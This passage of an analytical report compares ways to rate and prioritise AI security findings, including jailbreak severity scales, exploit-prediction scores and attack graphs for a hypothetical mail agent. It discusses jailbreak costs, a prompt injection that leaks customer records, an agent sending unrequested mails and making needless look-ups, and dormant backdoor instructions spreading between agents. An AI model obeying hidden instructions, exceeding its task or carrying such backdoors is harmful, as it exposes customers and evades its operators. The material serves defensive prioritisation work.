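The same baseline affects which requests Fable 5 refuses. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find counts as a high-risk dual use, which Anthropic aims to block. If other models or tools can already find the vulnerability, the search is a low-risk dual use, and Anthropic expects to allow many such requests. As rival models improve, requests will therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. Anthropic defends this policy by arguing that defenders gain more from learning what to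 fix than attackers gain from the same information.

However, Anthropic doesn't apply the baseline to everything it blocks. It prohibits help with ransomware, other malware and denial-of-service attacks, although criminals can get all of these elsewhere. A jailbreak could therefore defeat a safeguard in the most dangerous of Anthropic's four categories and still be rated CJS-0, if the ransomware it produced were no better than what is already for sale.

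### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework has the same four parts under slightly different names. An assessor scores each part from 0 to 3. The first two parts make up a severity score and the other two a likelihood score, and the final rating combines the two scores. Version 1.0 is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

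| | CJS | Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, 0 to 4. Top score: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts | Capability gain, 0 to 3. Top score: the model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Range of uses | Breadth. 0: works on a single vulnerability | Capability scope, 0 to 3. 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack, without redesign |
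| Effort to use | Ease of weaponization. More points for less effort and less prompting skill | Ease of deployment, 0 to 3. 0: a skilled person must steer. 3: a novice can set off an automated attack |
| Effort to find | Discoverability. 0: months of specialist work, or confidential. Full score: public | Ease of discovery, 0 to 3. 0: heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |
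| Combination | Sum of the four, which an assessor may raise | Severity plus likelihood, within limits that capability gain sets |
| Result | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to Critical |
| No capability gain | CJS-0, and scoring stops | Ordinary policies and security ratings apply instead |

Tom's Hardware calls the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second.

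Capability gain counts most in the Forum's scheme, where it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the formula. Because of the ceiling, a technique that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities can't get a high rating by being easy and well known. The floor presumably prevents a low rating for a very dangerous technique that is hard to find.

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site fails. Attackers can already hire someone to do this, or use a model with weaker safeguards, so the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain. It would score higher if the model could mount a better attack than those already for sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring 0 can still be harmful, and that developers should instead deal with it under their usage policies and standard security ratings.

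To define the top score for capability gain, CJS compares the output with an expert's work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely removes a mediocre model's safeguards therefore fits the Forum's description of a 3, because the model now performs like an unsafeguarded one. It also fits the description of a 0, because it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from better models. The rule that capability gain requires an improvement on existing tools should make the score 0, but the final version would be clearer if the definition of the top score also mentioned those tools.

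CJS and the Forum's scale also treat secrecy differently. Amazon reported the "fix this code" jailbreak privately to the government. Under CJS, an assessor could give it 0 for discoverability because a trusted reporter had kept it confidential, or the full score because almost anyone might find it by accident. The Forum's lowest score depends on how hard the technique is to find, so it wouldn't fit one this simple. The Forum's rule is better because asking one reporter to keep quiet doesn't stop attackers from discovering a simple technique themselves.

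### F5 and F6 on CJS

F5 produces insults, which don't help an attacker break into anything. Its capability gain is 0, so it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its 60% success rate. Strictly, a jailbreak that produces insults is outside the scope of a cyber scale.

F6 is harder to score because the testers recorded only that the model wrote expert attack code once in 2,000 attempts. An assessor would first have to give the same task to other available tools. If another tool can write equally good code, F6 is also CJS-0 and ties with F5, as it did in CVSS. If no other tool can, and the code works, capability gain could be as high as 4.

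The low success rate lowers ease of weaponization, because 2,000 attempts are a lot, although a script could make them. It might also lower capability gain, depending on what happened in the other 1,999 attempts. If the model refused, the script could discard the refusals and keep the one useful answer. If the model instead wrote 1,999 plausible programs that don't work, the attacker would need a way to tell the working one from the rest, and for some kinds of attack that takes an expert. The testers would have to check their logs to find out which happened.

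If the model refused the other attempts, the code attacks a single vulnerability and the testers have told nobody else, F6 gets 4 points for capability gain, very few for ease of weaponization and none for breadth or discoverability. The assessor could raise its provisional level if the vulnerability were new and in software that many companies use, because Anthropic says that an unreliable technique can still produce an output that needs a response.

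This is more useful to the mail agent's owner than the tie in CVSS, but it doesn't help with the rest of the list. F3 and F4, the needless look-ups and unrequested mails, involve no jailbreak. Anthropic excludes the disclosure of system prompts, which is F1. Capability gain is a poor measure of F2, which would give an attacker the company's customer records rather than a better way of attacking computers.

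### Can ratings fall while models grow more dangerous?

Because the baseline moves, jailbreak ratings can fall even as attackers become more capable. Suppose that by 2028 anyone can download a model that writes expert attack code. A jailbreak that gets the same code out of a commercial model would then be rated CJS-0, although attackers would be far better equipped than they are now.

The reply is that the rating is for deciding what to fix. If attackers can get the same code elsewhere, patching the jailbreak doesn't reduce what they can do, while a stricter classifier gets in the way of defenders. This is a good argument when nobody can recall the alternative, as with a scanner or a model that people have already downloaded.

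The argument is much weaker when the alternative is another company's jailbreak. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that produces the same expert code. Each company can say that its jailbreak adds nothing, because attackers could use the other company's model. Both jailbreaks are then CJS-0 and neither is urgent, although fixing both would take the code away from attackers. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read to include or exclude another company's jailbroken model. Assessors could avoid the problem by excluding from the baseline anything that another developer could still fix.

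0DIN's jailbreak score has no baseline for what attackers can already do, and it rises with each additional vendor whose models the technique defeats. On CJS, each additional vulnerable model is a reason to score capability gain lower, because an attacker could get the same output from that model. 0DIN's approach seems better for deciding whether the industry has a problem, and CJS for deciding whether one developer should act alone.

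A falling rating also matters less if people can see why it fell. A developer could publish the date of each assessment and the tools used for comparison, and separately record the jailbroken model's absolute capability. The officials who restricted Fable 5 seem to have cared mostly about absolute capability, which a CJS level doesn't include.

### Does the sum mix harm with probability?

Only the first two axes of CJS concern how much harm an attacker could do, even though the name includes "severity". The other two concern how soon the harm might happen and how likely it is. If someone posts a secret jailbreak on a public forum, its discoverability score goes from 0 to the maximum and its level may rise, although the attack it makes possible is no worse than before.

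Adding the two kinds of score also hides differences that matter when choosing a response. Jailbreak A scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else, so it is extremely powerful, but narrow, hard to use and secret. Jailbreak B scores 1 on each axis. Both total 4 and get the same provisional level. A developer might closely guard the details of A while working on a lasting fix, but just add a filter for B.

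The sum can be defended mathematically. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and multiplying becomes adding on a logarithmic scale. If every point on every axis makes the expected harm *b* times as large, then *g* points for capability gain and *e* points on the other axes multiply it by *b*ᵍ × *b*ᵉ = *b*ᵍ⁺ᵉ. The assessor then needs only the sum *g* + *e* to compare the expected harm of jailbreaks. With *b* = 3, jailbreaks A and B are both 3⁴ = 81 times as bad as the starting point, so they should get the same level.

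The defence fails if a point multiplies expected harm by more on one axis than on another. Suppose a point of capability gain multiplies it by 10 and a point on any other axis only doubles it. A is then 10⁴ = 10,000 times as bad as the starting point and B is 10 × 2³ = 80 times as bad, so A is 125 times as bad as B even though both are assigned the same level. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit" and doesn't estimate how much a point multiplies harm. The assessor can correct for this by raising A's level, but that level then depends on the assessor's judgement rather than the sum.

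The Forum's version is a little better here because the assessor works out severity and likelihood separately before combining them. Anthropic could get the same benefit by requiring developers to publish all four axis scores with the level, just as FIRST requires a CVSS score to be published with the answers behind it.

### What the two schemes don't cover

Both schemes rate jailbreaks without accounting for what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber argues that the four criteria will need to cover this, and expects some of the work to be left to individual companies, most of which won't do it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that Microsoft likewise judges an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The omission is serious for the company that runs the mail agent, but it matters less to the model's developer when the danger is in what the model writes, because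 attack code is equally useful whichever product it came from.

The scale's restriction to cyberattacks is a bigger limitation. Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover all computer crime, since they exclude theft from cryptocurrency wallets and scams that involve no malware. A jailbreak that gave detailed help with a biological weapon would need a different scale.

*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright among the harms that 0DIN's score covers. For each one, a test scores how much prohibited content the model produces, from 0 to 100. But a model can score very high by reciting a recipe from a public library book, without giving anyone a new ability.

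An assessor could in principle ask about capability gain in biology too, and Microsoft already considers whether harmful information was available elsewhere when it decides which reports to investigate. But measuring the gain would be much harder there. Anthropic could check the Fable 5 jailbreak by giving the same code to other models and seeing what they found. To learn whether a model's advice helps someone grow a pathogen, testers would have to compare people working with and without it, probably in a laboratory and with a harmless substitute.

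## Ranking by evidence of exploitation

CVSS and CJS both rate what an attacker could do with a weakness. Security teams also rank weaknesses by what attackers actually do, mainly because attackers ignore most of them. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, cites research that observed attacks on only 5% of software flaws, while companies fixed 16% of their flaws each month. Companies could therefore keep up with the attacked flaws if they could identify them.

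An attack also shows that attackers want what the flaw gives them, can write an exploit for it, and can reach systems that have the flaw. An analyst would otherwise have to guess at all three. Mell and Spring add that attackers tend to keep using an exploit once they have built it.

### Predicting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt, successful or not, to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, which also owns CVSS, releases new estimates daily for every published flaw in the CVE catalogue. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, the records of attempts come from honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers), intrusion-detection sensors and software on individual machines.

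The developers train a machine-learning model on a year of data about flaws and attacks, and the model learns how strongly each clue predicts an attack. They then test it on data from two later months. The clues include the type of flaw and whether a ready-made exploit exists in a public attack toolkit. SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, also lists dark-web monitoring and repositories of demonstration code among the sources. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* adds online discussion of flaws. The first version of EPSS used 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, and version 3 used about 1,500.

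The current version, the fifth, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, scheduled its release for 15 June 2026. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* compares versions 4 and 5 on how well each ranks exploited flaws above the rest. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514, where a random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

### EPSS against a CVSS cut-off

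FIRST uses three percentages to judge a rule for choosing which flaws to fix. Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it selects. Efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. A rule that selected every flaw would have 100% coverage, but also 100% effort and very low efficiency.

In FIRST's worked example, 139,473 flaws had a CVSS version 3 score on 1 October 2023, and attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them over the next 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have required 80,024 fixes and covered 3,166 of the targeted flaws. Fixing every flaw with an EPSS probability of at least 10% would have required 3,735 fixes and covered 2,435 of them. Empirical Security later ran a similar comparison for version 4 on about 239,000 flaws, but it chose an EPSS cut-off that covered roughly the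 same share of targeted flaws as the CVSS rule.

| Comparison | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | CVSS 7 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| October 2023 | EPSS 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| EPSS version 4 | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS version 4 | EPSS, similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The CVSS rule was only slightly better than chance at picking out exploited flaws. In October 2023, its efficiency was 4.0%, and choosing flaws at random would have had an efficiency of 2.8%. The EPSS rule took less work that month but missed more exploited flaws, 1,417 against 686 for the CVSS rule. The version 4 comparison is fairer because the two rules have about equal coverage, and in it EPSS cuts the work to less than an eighth.

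These figures come from the people who build and publish EPSS. The figures measure its success with the same kinds of sensors that supply its training data, so an attack that the sensors miss affects neither the training data nor the measured success. The comparison also puts CVSS at a disadvantage, since its Base scores aren't meant to predict attacks.

The bigger problem is that coverage counts every exploited flaw equally. A flaw that lets attackers deface a website adds as much to coverage as one that lets them shut down a hospital. The comparison is good evidence that EPSS predicts attacks far better than a CVSS cut-off, but it doesn't measure how much harm either rule prevents.

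### Known and likely exploitation

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers have exploited or tried to exploit in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each listed flaw to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of actual or attempted exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. Attacks on honeypots count as evidence, but scanning, security research and published exploit code don't. CISA doesn't consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, so a flaw that anyone could exploit stays off the list until there is reliable evidence of an attack.

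According to Mell and Spring, the list had only 1,228 entries in December 2024, about 0.5% of the CVE catalogue, partly because CISA limits it to flaws that matter to the US government or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies usually had two weeks to fix a listed flaw.

CISA revised its rules in June 2026 with a directive that tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others (CISA, 2026). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists four criteria: whether the flaw is on the KEV list, how exposed the affected system is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and what they could do once it succeeded. It also reports that the directive shortens the time for a fix to three days. Evidence of exploitation is now one of several criteria, along with severity.

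Neither EPSS nor the KEV list reliably identifies every flaw that attackers have exploited. The list may be incomplete, and EPSS predicts only exploitation in the next 30 days. Mell and Spring also say that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, because its developers left past attacks out of the model's inputs after finding that including them made its predictions worse. However, FIRST uses a flaw's addition to the KEV list as an input, so the inputs include some information about past attacks.

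Mell and Spring propose a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), which estimates the probability of past exploitation from a flaw's old EPSS scores:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₜ)

Each *p* is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period, scaled down if the last period is shorter. The probability that nobody observed an attack in one period is 1 − *p*, so multiplying these terms gives the probability that nobody observed an attack in any period. Mell and Spring treat the result as a lower bound because EPSS scores are too low once attacks have begun, though they accept that treating it as exact is also reasonable.

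Small probabilities add up quickly in this formula. In one of the paper's examples, a flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its LEV reached 0.70 over 20 periods.

The sum of the LEV values for a group of flaws estimates how many of them attackers have exploited. For 66,125 flaws published since March 2023, the sum was 1,006. It doesn't show which flaws were exploited, because most have very low probabilities and some of those will be exploited anyway. When Mell and Spring selected every flaw with an LEV above 10%, they captured less than 60% of CISA's list. They recommend using LEV to supplement KEV lists and say its margin of error is unknown because the attack data needed to test it isn't public.

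### Attack success and repeated attempts

AI auditors usually have no record of real attacks, so they attack the model themselves and report the attack success rate, which depends on what they count as a success. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to decide whether a model had given useful help with a dangerous request. People checked 600 responses and found that the graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. A reported rate can therefore be well below the true one.

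Testers can also report success within a fixed number of attempts. Timm and colleagues sent models each dangerous request ten times, without any jailbreak, and counted it as answered if at least one response gave real help. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 65%, so results are comparable only if testers allowed the same number of attempts.

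The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has the same form as LEV but uses one fixed probability. For F6, the jailbreak that produces expert attack code once in 2,000 attempts, it gave about a 63% chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts.

The 63% figure is correct only if the true success rate is exactly 1 in 2,000, but the testers estimated that rate from a single success. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 79,000 to about 1 in 360. The chance of at least one success in another 2,000 attempts could therefore be as low as 2.5% or as high as 99.6%. More testing would narrow this range, and it would be worth doing if a decision to release the model depended on F6.

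### When attempts are not independent

The formula can also fail because the attempts are related. Suppose one wording in every hundred gets attack code out of the model in 1 of 20 tries on average, and the other 99 never work. The average success rate is still 1 in 2,000. An attacker who uses a new wording each time has a 63% chance of success within 2,000 attempts, but one who repeats a single wording 2,000 times has only about a 1% chance. But once an attacker finds a wording that works, the next success takes only about 20 tries, so the average understates the danger.

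Defenders can also block the attacker's account. If each failed attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a block, F6 has about a 5% chance of succeeding first. An attacker with 20 accounts could raise that chance to about 62%, so this protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. Attackers who learn from each refusal do better than the formula predicts, because their success rate rises as they go.

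### The cost of finding a jailbreak

If an attacker can keep trying, the cost of finding a jailbreak that works may be more informative than the success rate. Timm and colleagues estimated this cost for four models in tests for FAR.AI in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques, most adapted from public sources, into 1,500 candidate jailbreaks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

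The researchers had 72 dangerous requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others, dropping it from a domain if it worked on fewer than half. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

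| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The figures for Grok and Gemini are averages, but $14,200 is a lower bound, not the amount the testers spent without success. Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using the same method should expect to spend at least that much. If universal jailbreaks were common among the candidates, the tests would very probably have found one. Finding none limits how common they can be, and therefore how little an attacker should expect to spend to find one.

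The cost depends heavily on the attacker's skill. About 6% of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. An experienced attacker might therefore need only one or two tries to find a jailbreak, but would still have to pay to confirm that it worked reliably.

The averages also treat each jailbreak as a separate discovery, even if many are variations on one idea. For a stricter estimate, Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two jailbreaks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to all candidates. If *N* jailbreaks are equally likely to pass the tests, the effective number of different ones is:

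effective number = N² ÷ (sum of the overlaps between all pairs)

The sum counts each pair in both orders and each jailbreak's overlap with itself, which is 1. Ten completely different jailbreaks count as ten. If ten jailbreaks instead have an overlap of one half in every pair, the sum is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55, and they count as about 1.8. The estimated cost is then 5.5 times as high as for ten completely different jailbreaks.

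The dollar figures depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, but the stricter estimate is $206. The models ranked in the same order in every variation Timm and colleagues tried, so the results are better for comparing safeguards than for predicting an attacker's budget.

A high cost on this test also doesn't mean a model is secure. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours. The two teams may have tested different versions of the safeguards or defined "universal" differently. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. These attacks are expensive but often work better against strong safeguards. The study tested chat responses rather than agents, and it did not check whether the dangerous advice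 was accurate. The cost therefore measures exploitability, and a team ranking jailbreaks still needs a separate estimate of severity.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing but common enough to matter once a model is widely used. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For example, after 3,000 clean runs of the mail agent, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or one failure every two days at 500 mails a day.

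In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small test by estimating, for each prompt, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't do so in the test. They can do this because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. For most prompts this probability is negligible, but for a few it is much higher, and those prompts cause most of the failures.

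The largest probability in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an unusually risky prompt. Jones and colleagues found that this rise is regular enough to extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. Their forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, on behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power.

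The method assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. This assumption is reasonable for F3 and F4, the needless look-ups and unrequested mails, if the company tests the agent on a fair sample of its real mail. It is less reasonable for F2 and F6, because attackers look for prompts that ordinary users would never send.

### The mail agent's findings by exploitation

F4 happens about 100 times a day and F3 about 50, both without an attacker, so they are the closest in the example to known exploited flaws. Nobody has recorded a real attack using any of the other four, so the company can rank those only by how easily an attack would succeed.

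| Finding | Chance in one attempt | Chance within ten attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, reveals its system prompt | 90% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| F5, produces insults | 60% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| F2, obeys a hidden instruction | 4% | 34% | 17 |
| F6, produces expert attack code | 0.05% | 0.5% | 1,386 |

This ranking puts the disclosure of a harmless system prompt above the possible theft of customer records. The success rate measures whether an attack would work, but not whether anyone would attempt it. EPSS reflects attackers' interests because its developers train it on what attackers do, but an auditor has to judge those interests separately. Customer records are worth money to a thief and sending 17 emails costs almost nothing, so the company should probably put F2 first among these four.

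### Limits of the evidence

AI findings are hard to rank this way mainly because the field has no equally mature record of exploitation in the wild. Empirical Security collects evidence of attacks on about 12,000 software flaws a month. Jailbreaks leave traces mostly in the developer's own logs, which outsiders can't see. Timm and colleagues cite reports of individuals using models to plan bombings, a terrorist group using them in its operations, and state hackers using them in cyberattacks. These reports show that misuse happens, but they don't give the share of known jailbreaks that attackers go on to use, which a system like EPSS would need to learn.

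A group linked to China was suspected of using the Fable 5 jailbreak, but the basis for the report was unclear, so it would not have met CISA's requirement for reliable evidence. Anthropic's logs were probably the best place to check, but Anthropic had a strong interest in the result. A shared record of exploitation would need outside access to such logs, or at least a requirement that developers report confirmed misuse.

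Evidence of exploitation also arrives after the harm has begun. This is tolerable for a flaw in common software, where thousands of other companies can learn from the first few attacks, but much less so if the first successful attack could kill many people. Predictions help only partly, since the WordPress flaw in Mell and Spring's example had an EPSS score of 0.00 for its first three months. Auditors cannot use the absence of attacks before a model's release to judge how dangerous a finding is.

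Past attacks may also become a worse guide to future ones as AI models make software exploits easier to build. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026) relays CISA's warning that AI may shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. If attackers currently ignore many flaws because the exploits take too much skill to write, a model that could write them would make those flaws more attractive targets, and EPSS would underestimate the danger until its training data included the new attacks.

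So far this kind of change seems to have been slow. Empirical Security reports that version 3 of EPSS lost only a little accuracy over two years. If the change speeds up, retraining EPSS more often would help, but defenders would still have less time to react, and so more reason to fix severe flaws in exposed systems before anyone attacks them. CISA's new directive includes exposure and technical impact among its criteria.

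## Ranking chains of findings together

CVSS, EPSS and the KEV list each assess one flaw at a time, but attackers can use several flaws in sequence. Luke Stephens, in *Vulnerability Prioritization Is Broken*, recalls finding three bugs in a web application in one afternoon. The first, rated medium, let him make the server send requests, but only to internal addresses. The second, rated low, leaked the names of internal machines. The third, rated informational, was a cloud role with more permissions than the server needed. Together they gave him credentials for the cloud environment, and he reported them as one critical finding.

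A team that worked through its queue from the highest score down would have reached these bugs last, if at all. Stephens, who runs a security consultancy, says that most real break-ins are sequences of unremarkable bugs. In 2002, *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, had already described combinations of exploits as the typical way into a network. Stephens adds that attackers used to save chaining for valuable targets because it took a skilled person's time, but AI agents can now try combinations with little effort.

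His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he wrote the article for HackerOne, which sells help with sorting findings. He also cites HackerOne's figures, such as a 540% rise in reports of prompt injection in a year, but these cover single weaknesses and don't show that anyone is combining them. If attackers do combine weaknesses, defenders should rank whole attack paths. The most urgent repair is then the one that blocks the worst paths, even if it fixes only a minor flaw.

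### FIRST's guidance on chained flaws

Under FIRST's user guide for CVSS, an analyst scoring a chain lists each flaw with its own score and gives a separate score for the combination.

In FIRST's example, flaw A gives an attacker complete control of a machine, but only if the attacker already has an ordinary account on it. Flaw B lets an outsider run code on the machine, with minor effects, if a user unwittingly helps. B therefore provides the foothold that A requires. FIRST takes the exploitability answers from B and the impact answers from A, and the CVSS formula then gives these scores:

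| | What the attacker needs | Damage | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | An internet connection and a user's unwitting help | Low | 5.3 (Medium) |
| A alone | An ordinary account on the machine | High | 8.5 (High) |
| B, then A | An internet connection and a user's unwitting help | High | 8.7 (High) |

The chain scores only 0.2 higher than A, so a team that already planned to fix A learns little from it. The team learns more about B, because the chain shows that this Medium flaw can lead to complete control.

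FIRST's written rule is to combine the least restrictive exploitability answers with the most damaging impact answers. An analyst who applied this rule to each metric separately would take "User Interaction: None" from A and score the chain 9.3, although the attacker still needs a user's help with B. FIRST's own example doesn't apply the rule this way. A safer rule is to keep every condition that no earlier step in the chain has satisfied.

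The mail agent's F2, the hidden instruction, is in effect already scored as a chain. Its score of 8.2 assumed that an attacker could use the instruction to leak customer records, which also requires the agent to look up those records and send them out. If an attacker could only change the wording of a reply, F2 would score 6.3.

FIRST's method has no term for the number of steps or their reliability, so a chain of six unreliable steps can score the same as a chain of two reliable ones. It also gives no rule for rating the individual flaws in a chain. If every flaw in a critical chain were rated critical, there would soon be too many critical flaws for the ranking to help anyone choose what to fix first. Ranking the repairs instead avoids this, but the analyst first has to know which chains each repair would block.

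### How an attack graph works

Network security analysts find these paths with attack graphs, which could also help CJS assessors look for linked findings. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed that a program could build these graphs automatically. Each node is a state of the attack, such as "the attacker has an ordinary account on machine 2", and each edge is an action that moves the attack from one state to another.

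The program needs a library of known attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. It can work backwards from the attacker's goal. It finds every step that would achieve the goal, checks whether the step's conditions could hold on this network, and then looks for steps that would create those conditions. A path is complete when it reaches something the attacker has at the start.

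Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), gave each action explicit preconditions and effects and used a model checker, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, to find every path to the goal. In their example, an attacker on the internet wants full control of machine 2, which runs a database. Machine 1 is on the same network. The attacker has four possible actions:

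| Action | What it requires | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a remote-access service | A connection to the service, which only machine 1 offers | Full control of machine 1 |
| Exploit a file-transfer service | A badly configured service | The target trusts logins from other machines |
| Log in remotely | That trust | An ordinary account on the target |
| Exploit a local program | An ordinary account and a vulnerable program | Full control of the target |

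The first action would probably score highest on its own, because it gives an outsider full control of a machine in one step. But removing any one of the other three actions would protect the database, while removing the first would not, since the attacker can use the other three directly against machine 2. Fixing the first flaw still helps somewhat, because the attacker can't avoid setting off the intrusion alarm without machine 1 as a base.

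Analysts can also estimate how likely each path is to succeed. If the steps are independent and step *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ*, then:

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

A path whose three steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. To find the most likely path, a program can give each edge a length of −log *pᵢ*. Adding lengths is then the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path is the shortest one, which existing methods can find quickly. Phillips and Swiler suggest getting the probabilities from experts, attack records and experiments. Because these estimates will be rough, they look at all paths nearly as short as the shortest. A step that many of these paths share is a good place to defend.

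The remaining task is to find the smallest set of fixes that removes at least one step from every path. No known method does this quickly for every large graph, but Jha and colleagues give a simple approximation. It lists the combinations of actions that lead to the goal, removes the action that appears in the most combinations, and repeats this until no combinations are left. If no action appears in more than *d* combinations, the set of removed actions is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*d* times as large as the smallest possible set, or about 2.9 times for *d* = 10. Phillips and Swiler also divide each defence's benefit by its cost, because one expensive fix may be worse than two cheap ones.

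### Attack graphs for AI agents

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) applies the method to AI agents. In its scenario, many agents carry a dormant destructive instruction, perhaps in an add-on or a shared memory, and a later message activates it. The damage also depends on what the agents are authorized to do, which targets they can reach, and whether the backups survive.

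The instruction can reach many agents by three routes: someone can plant it before release, someone can add it to an agent's stored data afterwards, or agents can pass it to one another. Scanning the model before release doesn't block the second route, because the instruction hasn't been added yet. Matsuoka therefore looks for minimal sets of controls that block all three routes. He thinks the most reliable controls are independent checks on what agents may do, protected backups, records of where stored data came from, and barriers to spread.

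Matsuoka also shows that two spread rates, each too low to sustain an outbreak alone, can sustain one together. Suppose there are two types of agent, and each infected agent infects on average 0.6 others of its own type and 0.5 of the other type. Each infected agent then infects 1.1 others in total, so the outbreak grows. In Matsuoka's version of this calculation, the growth factor is 1.092, and isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict an outbreak.

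### The mail agent's graph

The graph for F2, F3 and F4 starts with a stranger who can send the company an email. If the agent obeys an instruction hidden in the email (F2), the stranger controls what the agent does in that run. The agent can then look up customer records that its task doesn't need (F3), which puts other customers' data into its context. If it sends that data to an outside address (F4), the stranger gets it.

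The stranger can also take a shorter path. Because the agent's job is to answer mail, the stranger can ask it to include the records in its reply. Testers had no reason to record replying to an email as a finding, because there is nothing wrong with it. Jha and colleagues do include a normally legitimate action, remote login, among the attacker's actions. An auditor who connected only the six findings would miss the path through the reply and wrongly conclude that blocking outside addresses prevents the leak.

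| Repair | Effect on the two paths | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model so that F2 falls from 4% to 0.4% | Both stay open | Keep sending mails until the agent obeys one |
| Let the agent write only to the person it is answering | Closes the path through F4 | Ask for the records in the reply |
| Let the agent open only the record of the customer it is answering | Closes both for other customers' records | Forge a customer's address and have that one record sent elsewhere |

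The company should therefore limit access to records first, although F2 is the only one of the three with a CVSS score. This also helps when nobody is attacking, because a needless look-up can no longer put another customer's data into an email that the agent sends unasked. The company should limit the addresses next, to stop the attack with a forged sender. Reducing F2 is still worthwhile, because a hidden instruction could do other damage, such as making the agent send false promises in the company's name.

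This ranking doesn't need a path probability. Multiplying the three recorded rates wouldn't give one, because the testers measured F3 and F4 in runs with no attacker.

### EchoLeak

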